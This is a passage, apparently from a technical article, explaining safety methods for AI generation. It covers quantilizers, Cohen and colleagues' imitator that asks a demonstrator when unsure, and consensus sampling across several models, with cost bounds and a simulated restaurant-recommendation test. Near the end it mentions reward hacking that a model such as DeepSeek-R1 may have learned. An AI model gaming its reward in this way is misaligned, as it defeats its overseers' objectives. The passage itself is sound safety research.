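| Usual | 90% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Unusual but safe | 8% | 4.9% | 3% | 3% |
| Harmful | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | – | 7% |

If the third description is true, the imitator never takes the harmful action by itself. An ordinary imitator that averaged the three would take it 0.7% of the time, and a quantilizer could then select it.

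The imitator ranks the descriptions by their probability given the data so far. For a fixed number α, it keeps a description as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. If the true description starts with probability w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. While the true description is kept, the cost bound holds with the demonstrator's expected cost in place of the imitator's. A smaller α lowers the limit on the chance of dropping the true description but leads to more questions.

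Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The imitator began with 531,441 possible descriptions of the agent and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over about 12,300 recommendations, it asked for help an average of 487 times (4%), and no client left. If all descriptions start out equally likely, the chance of ever dropping the true one is below one in 100 million. The theoretical guarantee on the number of questions is much weaker. It limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking to about 10⁵⁰ here, so the imitator could ask every time without exceeding it.

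No practical version exists for language models, because nobody can list every plausible description of a person's behaviour, and the guarantee fails if the true one is missing. Cohen and colleagues suggest in their later paper on KL penalties that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the list. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

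*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that does run on a group of models. It draws an answer from one of k models at random. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average over all k. After R rejections it gives no answer. With s = 1, each round returns an answer with exactly the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, as in the last column of the table. If giving no answer has zero cost, the expected cost over R rounds is at most R times the average cost of the safest s models. A quantilizer that samples only from accepted answers has a different bound, because excluding the rejected draws raises the probability of every accepted answer. If each round accepts an answer with probability Z, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/(qZ) times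 the same average cost. With q = 0.1 and Z = 1%, the factor is 1,000.

The designer doesn't need to know which models are safe, only that at least s of them are. That is harder to assume for models trained on the same teacher's answers, because they may all have copied the same fault. The models must also give similar probabilities to the same text, so the method may reject almost all long answers.

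A language model can replace the demonstrator in Cohen and colleagues' design, and it could answer the imitator's questions for far less money than a person. But the guarantee would then bound the quantilizer's expected cost only relative to that model's. If the demonstrator were DeepSeek-R1, the quantilizer's expected cost would be at most 1/q times R1's, and R1's would include the cost of any reward hacking it had learned. A designer who could run R1 could get the same bound without an imitator by quantilizing R1 directly.
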